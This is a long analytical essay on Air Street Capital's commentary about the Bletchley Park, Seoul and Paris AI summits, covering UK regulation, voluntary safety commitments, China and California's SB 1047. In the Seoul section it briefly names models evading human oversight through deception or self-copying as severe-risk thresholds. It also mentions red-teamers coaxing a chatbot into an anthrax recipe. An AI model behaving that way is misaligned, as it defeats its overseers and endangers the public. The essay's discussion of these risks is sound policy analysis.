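# Air Street Capital on the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

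## Air Street Capital, its publications and the summit series

Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm that invests only in artificial intelligence companies. Nathan Benaich, who holds a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research, founded the firm and runs it as sole general partner. The firm says it is best known for the State of AI Report, an annual slide deck that Benaich started in 2018 with the investor Ian Hogarth. It also publishes essays and a monthly newsletter. The firm commented on each of the three international AI summits that governments held between November 2023 and February 2025. Its commentary consists of one long essay, a shorter one on China, a few newsletter paragraphs and parts of the State of AI Reports.

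### The summits and their vocabulary

Britain hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023; later summits dropped "safety" from their official titles. Participants agreed to meet again every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21–22 May 2024. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 (DFRLab, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025). President Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-hosted it, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

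AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over them. Researchers had pursued it for more than a decade, but CSIS dates senior policymakers' interest to only a few years before the Seoul summit and treats Bletchley Park as a break with an earlier official focus on "AI ethics". The summits dealt mostly with frontier AI. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the definition used at Seoul: highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Because the standard rises as models improve, a model that meets it one year may no longer do so the next.

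Much of Air Street's commentary depends on the difference between binding rules and voluntary commitments. Binding rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, have a law behind them and an authority that can punish a breach. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View June 2024* (2024) reports that the Council of the EU approved the Act on 21 May 2024. The Seoul summit opened the same day. Under the Act's first draft, fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Hogarth and Benaich (2021), *State of AI Report*. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract enforces. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly government later. None of the three summits made law. The online summary of Benaich (2023), *State of AI Report 2023*, cautions that summits and talks about codes of conduct can signal political attention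 without creating the obligations or enforcement powers that come with binding rules.

### The firm's money

Air Street mostly invests in very young companies. Fortune (2020) reported that the firm's new fund would make 20 to 25 investments averaging about $700,000, half of them in biomedicine. Benaich believed that generalist investors could not properly assess AI companies at such an early stage. The firm announced a second fund of $121 million in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit, and a third of $232 million in 2026. Air Street Capital says in its profile that it has backed more than 60 companies, including Synthesia (video), ElevenLabs (synthetic voices), Wayve (self-driving cars) and Delian (autonomous defence systems). Frontier AI models are first on its list of investment areas, so rules for developers of these models could apply to companies it partly owns.

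The firm disclosed this interest before the first summit. In *Staying the course*, the long essay of 2023, Air Street Press said it should surprise nobody if an investor in AI companies was "sceptical of the most pessimistic narratives", and that this outlook shaped the essay's argument. The disclosure is frank but names no holdings. The newsletter does identify some, using asterisks in its list of funding rounds to mark companies in which the authors own shares. The issue that covers Paris, Air Street Press (2025), has four asterisks, all well away from the passage on the summit. It also opens by congratulating Fern Labs, a software company, on a funding round from Air Street, and notes near the end that Benaich had been a lead investor in Ravelin, a fraud-prevention company that had just been sold.

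The essay's central concern is that heavy regulation burdens small developers and protects large incumbents. Air Street invests in small developers, which gives it a strong incentive to believe this. That incentive is a reason to check the essay's premises and to notice which drawbacks the firm leaves out, but the claim may still be true.

The word "independent" also calls for caution. Air Street Capital, in *About the State of AI*, uses it to contrast the annual report with work that vendors sponsor. The report may be independent of sponsors, but its publisher is an investor whose own profile describes the research as a guide to its investments. Benaich is open about the overlap. In the newest edition, Benaich (2026), *State of AI Report 2026*, he cites his stakes in Wayve and three other companies to support his optimism about robotics.

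### Essays, newsletter paragraphs and slides

All three kinds of text now appear on one site, Air Street Press. The firm set it up around the start of 2024 to combine its separate feeds, and moved its earlier essays there. Portfolio announcements run in the same stream as policy analysis. In the site's welcome note, the firm listed "campaigning for policy change" among the things it had done since its earliest days, along with organising meet-ups and sharing advice for founders.

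The long essay is the most substantial of these publications, and it sets out its reasoning clearly enough that readers can see where they disagree. In more than 2,000 words, it explains why the firm preferred British policy to the European alternative and concedes weaknesses in the British plan, chiefly thin resources at the regulators and unsettled questions of legal liability. The firm wrote both summit essays before the event, however, so they offer advice and cannot assess what the governments did at Bletchley Park. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* for 2023 lists them between the August newsletter and the September announcement of the second fund, and the government had not yet published the agenda or the guest list when the firm wrote the longer one.

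The newsletter has the opposite strengths. Benaich put its readership at close to 25,000 subscribers in January 2024, and it comes out soon after events. The Seoul issue is dated 2 June 2024, eleven days after that summit closed, and the Paris issue followed its summit by less than three weeks. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2024) gives the Seoul summit three paragraphs, about 260 words, before turning to the departures from OpenAI, which interested the writers more. Paris gets a single paragraph of about 120 words, between one on the European Commission's plans and one on the spread of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Passages this short show what the writers thought worth noticing that month and whether they liked it, but they contain little argument, and it would be a mistake to attribute a theory of international governance to the firm based on them.

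Slides in the annual report fall somewhere between the two. A typical slide has a headline claim, a chart or picture, and a few bullet points. Outside reviewers read the deck before publication, which makes its facts more reliable than those in a newsletter aside, but a headline of a dozen words leaves no room for qualification. The 2023 edition came out on 12 October, three weeks before Bletchley Park. The 2024 edition came out almost five months after Seoul and the 2025 edition eight months after Paris, so only the later editions could cover a summit in retrospect.

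The report also contains forecasts, and Benaich grades them a year later, something few commentators on AI policy do with their own predictions. On the report's website Benaich, in *State of AI Report*, gives the record for 59 forecasts made from 2018 to 2024:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31 |
| Partly correct | 8 |
| Wrong | 20 |
| Strict success rate, all topics | 53% |
| Success rate on industry | 75% |
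| Success rate on research | 63% |
| Success rate on geopolitics | 38% |

Air Street's forecasting record is weakest on the topic that includes the summits. The firm also grades its own forecasts, and at least one grade looks generous. The 2022 edition predicted that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that agree with people's. The next edition, Benaich (2023), *State of AI Report*, marks the forecast correct because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion. Anthropic does a great deal of safety research, but it also builds and sells frontier models, and most of that money was unlikely to go to alignment.

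### Who wrote what

"Air Street" is shorthand for a very small group of people. Hogarth and Benaich wrote the report together from 2018 to 2022. In June 2023 the British government appointed Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit for work on the safety of advanced models. *Staying the course* commends the taskforce's £100 million budget and clear remit without mentioning that connection. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former fellow at the firm, was a second tie to the government. He became the first frontier AI researcher at Britain's technology ministry and advised on safety and computing power before the taskforce existed.

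Alex Chalmers joined Air Street Capital in August 2023, just as the firm began to write about the summit. He came from Milltown Partners, a consultancy where he had advised technology companies, including AI laboratories, on policy and positioning. In a letter to subscribers on 7 January 2024, Benaich explained that young companies needed help with regulation and "strategic communications", and that Chalmers would lead that work for Air Street and its portfolio companies. Benaich also wrote that the firm had produced a run of essays, the sixth State of AI Report and several newsletters in the months after Chalmers arrived.

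The essay on British policy uses "we" throughout and is best read as the firm's position. Benaich and Chalmers both signed the Seoul newsletter. The credits for the annual report conflict. Benaich's website lists him as sole author from 2023 onwards, but *State of AI Report 2024* lists both him and Chalmers under the heading "About the authors" (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024). In the archive of Benaich's *Guide to AI*, the title under which the newsletter also goes out, the issue of 2 February 2025 has both names, while the issue of 2 March, which covers Paris, has only Benaich's. The March issue uses "I" where the Seoul issue used "we". Any change of tone between the two summits may therefore partly reflect a change of writer, and the Paris paragraph is safest treated as Benaich's personal opinion.

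### Safety in the reports before 2023

The firm was writing about AI safety before governments took up the subject. In the 2021 report, Hogarth and Benaich wrote that fewer than 50 researchers worked on it full-time at the major AI laboratories, and that fewer than 100 people worked on long-term alignment research at seven leading organisations, including universities. The report's team made both counts itself. The report also cited a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in which 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. In their launch note, Benaich and Hogarth (2021) warned that safety research lagged behind the commercial, civil and military use of AI.

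In 2021 safety was still covered in the slides on politics. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) gave it its own section for the first time in *State of AI Report 2022*, published just before the release of ChatGPT, and described the section's subject as catastrophic risk from highly capable future systems. They explained their forecast about alignment funding by saying that people were becoming aware of the danger of "letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety". The report kept the safety section after Hogarth left.

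*Staying the course* is right that the report had pointed two years earlier to small safety teams and thin investment in alignment. But this is little evidence of what the firm thought governments should do, because wanting laboratories to hire more safety researchers is compatible with almost any view on that question. The firm's view of government did harden. In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich called the EU "heavy handed" but described its draft AI Act as a step in the right direction, while reporting doubts about whether anyone could enforce it. By January 2024 Benaich was calling the Act a retrograde move. By then the draft had gained rules for general-purpose models, and the report's authorship had changed.

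### Writing to change policy

Air Street has campaigned successfully on policy before, over university spinouts, the companies that researchers found on the basis of their academic work. British universities often took large shares of such companies and negotiated slowly. In 2021 the firm launched Spinout.fyi to collect and publish data on the terms of these deals, and for more than two years it followed up with essays, newspaper opinion pieces and case studies. The Treasury commissioned an independent review, which appeared in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. According to Benaich, the government accepted several of the firm's proposals, among them smaller university stakes, a standard public agreement and more openness about terms. He explained the success by saying that change comes only to those prepared to "repeat in public what you say on WhatsApp". This is his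 own account of his influence, and others had also pressed for reform, but it leaves little doubt that the firm's writing was meant to change policy.

He placed the summit essays in the same tradition. The January letter lists the defence of British AI regulation and the warning about closer ties with China under "European Dynamism", the firm's heading for its work on government and enterprise. It presents an appearance before a House of Lords committee as the culmination of that year's effort. The firm published the two essays as part of a campaign, while the British government was still deciding what its summit would be.

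## Bletchley Park, November 2023: support for British policy and opposition to inviting China

Air Street Press' *Staying the course* (2023), a long essay subtitled "reflections ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit", came out on 17 August 2023, eleven weeks before the summit. It defends what the British government called its "pro-innovation" policy, set out in a white paper earlier that year. Under that policy, ministers passed no general AI law and left existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Air Street thought the government was wavering. Prominent researchers had signed letters warning of extinction, and the EU and China were writing stricter rules. In May, the AI minister had written to The Economist to dispute its description of the policy as "light-touch". Air Street Press pointed out that the magazine had taken the term from the government itself.

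### The argument for existing regulators

The essay starts from Air Street's view that rules should not try to reduce the probability of harm to zero, because legal products have valuable uses and restrictions sacrifice some of that value. Societies allow many dangerous everyday items with few controls because people need them and few misuse them. Air Street argued that anyone who proposes a restriction should therefore consider its drawbacks too. The firm quoted the philosopher Chris Freiman, who objects to comparing a perfect state with an imperfect market. It accused critics of British policy of making that comparison when they treated regulation as having no drawbacks and regulators as fully rational.

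Few people would dispute the principle, but the comparison with everyday items works best for harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from. The government had called its summit to discuss much larger harms. How much precaution is proportionate depends partly on how likely those harms are, and Air Street declined to "relitigate the academic AI safety debate".

The next premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy. A language model that drafts a sales email poses little danger, but bad advice from the same model on a drug dose could kill someone. Air Street concluded that risk depends mostly on context and should be judged by the people who know that context best. It cited British regulators with decades of experience. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, knows how to set minimum standards for medical devices. The Information Commissioner's Office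 had adapted privacy rules to online platforms and investigated facial recognition. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision, and Air Street credited it with helping a generation of financial technology companies emerge.

The firm also drew on the history of the personal computer. Britain extended existing consumer standards to PCs and passed specific laws, such as the Computer Misuse Act, once real problems had appeared. It never set up a "Government Office for the PC". Air Street expected AI regulation to follow the same path. The white paper, it noted, planned a central team to look for risks needing action from ministers, and the plan did not prevent tighter rules later.

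Benaich made the same case to a House of Lords committee that autumn. In notes Air Street Press published afterwards, he added that governments do not normally regulate heavily against hypothetical future risks. The MHRA is a poor example for that claim, because it requires evidence of safety before a company may sell a new medicine.

### Who would pay for a new regime

Air Street's main example of the alternative was the EU's AI Act. Officials prepared the first draft in 2019–20, before the surge of interest in foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), and it did not cover them. Legislators added rules for these models late and, in the firm's view, in a "slapdash" way, so many providers would face two overlapping sets of obligations. The European Parliament's version also required each member state to name a single supervisory authority. Air Street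 feared this would take decisions about medical AI away from the agencies that understood medicine, and that the new bodies would compete for the same few experts.

The late addition of foundation models to the EU's law shows how quickly a detailed technology law can age, but it is weaker support for British policy. The EU's first draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which is close to Air Street's principle that context determines risk. Foundation models fitted badly because they have no single use. A scheme that relies on sector regulators, as Britain's does, has the same difficulty.

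Air Street supported its claim that regulation hurts small developers most with the example of open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. Several providers of these models would have faced the same burden as the largest technology companies. Air Street thought the EU had already made this mistake with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the firm blamed for reducing competition and entrenching the companies it was aimed at. The essay gives no figures for this. A fixed cost plausibly hurts a company of ten people more than one of ten thousand, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and Air Street had a financial interest in the answer.

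In his notes for the Lords, Benaich also pointed to a different cause of concentration, the cost of computing power. He called it "essentially inevitable" that only a few companies would build the most powerful models. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs. An official review had recommended 3,000, and some corporate laboratories already had ten times that number. If computing costs keep small companies away from the frontier anyway, rules confined to frontier developers would do little damage to competition there. Rules that also covered smaller models, or companies building products on top of large ones, would threaten competition more, because Benaich expected it to be livelier in those parts of the market.

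The other worry was regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. In July 2023 the largest AI developers had announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body to shape good practice and deal with governments. The Forum admitted only companies that had deployed a frontier model and shown a commitment to safety, and it defined both terms itself. Air Street called it a closed shop. The Lords committee, which had heard evidence from Benaich, later shared much of this concern. SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture and found government policy too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. But the companies set up the Forum themselves, while their obligations were still mostly voluntary, so leaving the law unchanged does not keep incumbents away from ministers.

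### Admitted weaknesses and the early-access agreement

Air Street conceded that regulators new to AI would need more resources. This is a serious concession because the British plan depends on their competence. The firm wrote that companies and campaign groups have their own agendas and cannot replace expertise inside government. It recommended better pay for technical staff and cited ARIA, a British research funding agency that the government had exempted from civil service pay scales. It also argued that a new AI regulator would face the same shortage of expertise. That is true, but the British plan requires specialists in every regulator rather than a single team.

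The firm also thought the white paper was too optimistic about legal liability. Its essay proposed no rule, but Benaich suggested a way to divide liability in his notes for the Lords. Developers would be liable for their training data, resistance to attack and adequate testing before release, but not for every later use, such as a business customer retraining the model badly or a user acting maliciously.

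Air Street wanted Britain to present its approach at the summit with confidence, "not to panic about whether or not we are falling behind". It suggested that the government take three steps, none of which required a new AI law: support organisations that evaluate models, give more resources to open-source projects and make red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) normal practice.

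The firm's best evidence that this could work was an agreement the prime minister had announced two months earlier. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Air Street observed that he had achieved this without "a single sentence of legislation". It described the deal as early access to the companies' most powerful models, which is somewhat more than Sunak had announced, since "priority" access need not come before release and he gave no dates. Sunak also said in the speech that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. This conflicts somewhat with the firm's view that being a "regulatory superpower" is a poor consolation prize.

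The praise has held up fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, while the company was withholding the model from the public. But the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their best models. The arrangement also makes a few large companies trusted partners of government, a position Air Street had criticised the Frontier Model Forum for seeking.

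### The invitation to China

Air Street published its second essay, Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, within weeks of the first, as the government appeared to be preparing to invite Beijing. In the summary, Air Street argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, and that they had yet to agree on many of the issues among themselves. The firm thought calls for Chinese participation illustrated a "lack of seriousness" in proposals for global AI governance generally.

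The government invited China anyway. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, told The Independent that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded a leading AI nation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports that Sunak conceded some people wanted China left out, but said a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, supported the decision in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He accepted the concerns about Chinese surveillance but argued that global rules would mean little without China's signature, and that leaving it out would not slow its AI development.

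GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, an account of an expert workshop, records that several participants saw a brief opportunity to include China. China was likely to be absent from other important forums, such as the G7, and might reject principles that Western states had started to write without it. One participant opposed an invitation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later stressed that rivals share interests, since no government wants terrorists to be able to develop a biological weapon easily, whichever country built the model that helps them.

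China attended, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the first day. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* treats the summit's declaration, which China signed, as a clear sign of progress. On the second day a smaller group agreed on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union in that group, but not China. The host kept the more sensitive work among friendly governments, which partly met Air Street's objection. The fear of subversion was also weaker than it would be for a permanent organisation, because the summit created no international body with votes or a budget.

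The effect of the invitation is harder to judge. China has since formed a counterpart to the safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that its main function is to represent the country in international discussions of AI. That suggests some willingness to talk outside the United Nations, China's preferred venue. But according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), China did not endorse the second summit's declaration because it thought the emerging consensus excluded its views and those of developing countries.

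### The results, and the newsletters afterwards

Air Street's tone was warmer after the summit. Air Street Press (2023) wrote in its 5 November newsletter that the event had "defied expectations" when much of the British political press was hoping for an embarrassment. It called the summit "a powerful sign of the UK's convening power". The passage does not mention China's attendance, although the gathering was unusual partly because Chinese and American ministers both came. It also neither repeats nor withdraws Air Street's objection, made two months earlier, to inviting China.

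The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists four main results, and the newsletter covered two of them.

| Result | What it contained | November newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | A first shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks, with a promise to build common evidence | Reports it as a shared agenda |
| Safety testing plan | Companies would support independent testing of their next models; governments would develop the capacity to test | No mention |
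| UK AI Safety Institute | A public body to test models and research their safety | Reports the plan |
| "State of the Science" report | A review of frontier AI risks under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | No mention |

In the testing statement, the UK government said that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, which leaves each of them free to do little. The AI Safety Institute was the most concrete result. It turned the taskforce that Hogarth chaired into a permanent body. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the institute's partners.

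The summit did well on Air Street's requests about evaluation and red-teaming. It did less for open-source developers, as participants debated whether open models were a danger or a benefit without reaching a conclusion. Britain kept its policy but faced pressure to change it. According to the UK government, several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, at least above certain levels of capability.

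Martin thought the summit was a very good idea and well executed overall, though he admitted that its agreements contained little detail. He drew a comparison with the early internet, whose designers had not expected people to abuse it and which prompted no similar discussion in time. He valued the summit mainly for creating a group of officials and experts who would have to meet again, with deadlines to work towards. Much like Air Street, he saw AI risks as largely separate problems and worried that talk of extinction would divert effort from present harms, as warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" once had. But he favoured making the companies that build and run insecure systems liable for them, a broader responsibility than Benaich had proposed.

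The November newsletter also reported complaints from founders of young companies, made in a joint report by two think tanks and a start-up lobby group, that the attention to safety was distracting the government from putting AI to use. Air Street Press criticised President Biden's new executive order for using the amount of computation in a model's training as a regulatory threshold. It argued that companies adapt to such limits, so regulators are always catching up. As an example, it cited American chip controls, after which Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the performance limit.

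The newsletter of 10 December no longer mentioned the summit. Air Street Press (2023) instead discussed the crisis at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then failed to prevent his return. Air Street thought "Team Safety" had gained much public attention during 2023 but that the episode showed the limits of attention. In its view, it was naive to expect companies to finance "efforts to sabotage their bottom line". The remark is shrewd, and it also applies to the early-access agreement the firm had praised in August, which depends on companies continuing to cooperate when a test result might delay a profitable product.

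### What sector regulators do not cover

The December issue also reported a deal on the EU's AI Act, with transparency requirements for all foundation models and tougher rules for high-impact ones. The EU had thus chosen to regulate the models themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, explains that Britain instead has existing regulators govern AI at the point of use, which leaves the development of frontier models unregulated.

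This directly challenges the essay's central premise. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic product and a financial regulator can examine a lender's software, but neither has authority over how a developer trains the model both products use, or over the answers that model gives private users. The Star describes researchers at the AI Security Institute bombarding a chatbot with automated questions until it produced a recipe for anthrax. That danger comes from the model's general abilities, and no sector's regulator is responsible for it. Some ideas raised at Bletchley Park, such as government tests early in a training run, would apply before the model had any use to regulate.

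The policy Air Street defended partly answered the critics, because it included the safety taskforce and a central team to monitor risks. Those bodies could find a dangerous model but had no power to stop a company from releasing it. Sunak's government later moved a little towards the critics. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, it said it would consider binding measures for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems in certain circumstances, but had no short-term plans for them. The Labour government elected in 2024 proposed such measures for its first term, yet its opening legislative programme contained no AI bill. Holmes (2026), in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, was still arguing for one in the House of Lords in February 2026.

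## Seoul, May 2024: doubts about voluntary commitments

Air Street approved of the Bletchley Park summit but had doubts about its successor in Seoul. In its newsletter of 2 June 2024, Air Street Press called the engagement at Seoul "welcome" but thought much of the work felt like "a replication of the much-vaunted Bletchley Declaration". Sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary promises on assessing and managing risk. Air Street compared these to a customer's non-binding letter of interest, which it said everyone in a start-up knows "doesn't mean anything", and asked why the companies' promises should mean more. It already saw signs that "these companies aren't playing ball".

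The firm also questioned whether such summits were a good use of anyone's time, citing "the lack of any real movement" and the leak of a near-final text of the main statement to Politico before the summit opened. The leak is weak evidence for that doubt, because officials usually settle the wording of a declaration before leaders meet, and an early draft can still contain something new.

A summit would normally have led the newsletter's safety coverage, but this one seemed "something of a sideshow" next to events at OpenAI, one of the sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future superhuman systems, had both left. Departing staff had also had to choose between their vested shares and the right to criticise the company. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, relayed a Fortune report that OpenAI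 had never given Leike's team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. That report would have supported Air Street's comparison better than anything in its passage on Seoul.

### What governments and companies agreed

Air Street counted two government statements, neither of which China signed. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces three documents, but one is an annex to another, so a count of two or three is defensible.

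| Document | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals; national rules that work together |
| Statement of Intent (annex) | The same | Cooperation on safety science, with the aim of an international network |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Plans to identify thresholds for severe risk |
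| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | A published safety framework from each company before the summit in France |

Chinese officials did take part in person, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the commitments.

"Replication" is a fair description of the Declaration, which is general throughout, but it fits the Ministerial Statement less well. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed there for the first time to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Examples of such abilities included helping someone acquire a biological weapon and evading human oversight by deception or self-copying. The countries were still only planning to write proposals, which they aimed to have ready for the Paris summit.

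Air Street's passage also left out the network of safety institutes. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that new topics had diluted the series, but counted the institutes as a substantive result. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, and governments committed to linking them in the Statement of Intent. The omission is surprising because Air Street had argued for more technical expertise inside government.

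The company promises were more specific than the newsletter's reference to "certain steps around risk assessment and management" suggests. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, each company would assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds, could change its approach if it explained why, and could withhold some commercially sensitive information.

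The newsletter said that Yoshua Bengio's panel had listed a range of risks, "notably not extinction", but the panel's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) does raise the subject. Its section on loss of control quotes the statement by several hundred researchers that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The report gives the idea little weight, calling the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and noting that losing control of some systems need not be catastrophic. Air Street was right about the emphasis, but its readers could have wrongly concluded that the panel had ignored extinction. The final *International AI Safety Report* (2025) directly names extinction as a hypothesised outcome.

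### Testing the letter-of-interest comparison

Air Street gave no example of companies failing to cooperate, but it probably had in mind a Politico story from late April. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four leading developers had agreed to testing before release around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, but three of them had yet to give the British institute access for it. It is less clear whether they had broken a promise, because Sunak's public wording had been imprecise.

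The comparison is right about enforcement, since the companies gave up little by signing. But a customer's letter is usually private and may never require the customer to do anything, whereas the Seoul companies publicly promised to produce a particular document by a set date. Outsiders can check whether it exists, compare it with competitors' documents and embarrass a company that has none. Legislators can later make the same document compulsory.

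The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. The list of signatories had grown by then, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which was updated three days before the summit. The count closest to the deadline is in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which found that 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025. Companies had announced more than half of them in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This suggests that the deadline had some effect. Seoul deserves less credit for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes as models for the commitments.

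Progress then stopped at twelve of the twenty signatories. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that the other eight, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, and a study published that December also counted twelve. The promise was worth more than Air Street implied, since 60% of signatories kept it, though the late companies faced no formal penalty.

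The contents of the frameworks further support the firm's doubts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Outside audits could help show whether companies keep their commitments, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission them. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported campaigners' concern that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments in how it released new models.

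Legislators did take up part of the Seoul text. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The requirement to publish safety plans closely resembles the central promise made at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues say new laws increasingly build company frameworks into their reporting requirements. How much Seoul contributed is uncertain. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits the bill's recommendations to an expert group that California's governor had convened. Britain has moved more slowly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that Labour's planned bill would make the voluntary commitments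 binding.

### The earlier praise for voluntary access

Less than a year before Seoul, Air Street had praised Sunak's early-access agreement, which was also voluntary. The two positions can be reconciled, because an investor could reasonably trust Sunak's deal more. It involved three companies and a government team that would notice if one of them didn't provide a model, whereas at Seoul sixteen companies promised to write their own standards.

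Air Street did not draw this distinction, and its own evidence counts against making it. The Seoul commitments were less than two weeks old when the newsletter appeared, so companies had hardly had time to break them. If the complaint about cooperation referred to the Politico story, the failure was in the kind of access agreement Air Street had praised.

That failure was partly temporary. In its July issue, Air Street Press reported that Anthropic had submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release, which was "to our knowledge" the first time a major laboratory had done so. By October, Google DeepMind had also made some of its Gemini models available, according to the 2024 State of AI Report by Benaich and Chalmers. They warned that the institute's evaluations would depend on "the goodwill of industry", a limitation the firm had not mentioned when it praised the original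 deal.

### California's SB 1047

The same newsletter opposed a bill that would have replaced voluntary promises with law for some developers. SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have created safety and liability rules for the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, sponsored it, and the state senate passed it in the week of the Seoul summit.

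Air Street objected first to the bill's scope. The bill covered any model trained with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The firm argued that more computation does not guarantee better performance. If somebody trained a poor model at that scale, much smaller models might equal it and fall under the law. A large company might even do this deliberately to burden its competitors. The drafting problem was real, but such sabotage is far-fetched, since the company would have to spend a great deal on a weak model and persuade a regulator to treat it as the standard.

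The newsletter's second objection was that developers of open-source models would need a remote "kill switch" and the ability to delete every copy and derivative, which is practically impossible once other people have downloaded a model. Wiener had already answered this in an open letter that Transformer quoted nine days before the newsletter came out. He said that developers had to be able to shut down models only "while those models remain in their possession". Transformer accepted his correction but said that developers of extremely hazardous models would have had to stop others from adapting them to cause critical harm, and that nobody knew how to build irreversible safeguards into an open model.

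Air Street Press' follow-up essay, *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, no longer mentioned the kill switch and focused on liability for other people's misuse and the duty to show that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. Air Street thought search engines and well-stocked libraries would struggle to meet that standard.

California mattered to the firm because it showed who was winning the argument with legislators. Debate on X looked evenly matched, the firm wrote in its newsletter, but in practice "one side has done a significantly better job at engaging and persuading policymakers". According to the essay, safety advocates had built think tanks with neutral names, published research and offered proposals that sounded technical and modest, while their opponents posted memes. The campaign sounds less polished in one supporter's account, Astral Codex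 Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, in which a woman asked to explain AI risk to a state senator works out her pitch in the car on the way.

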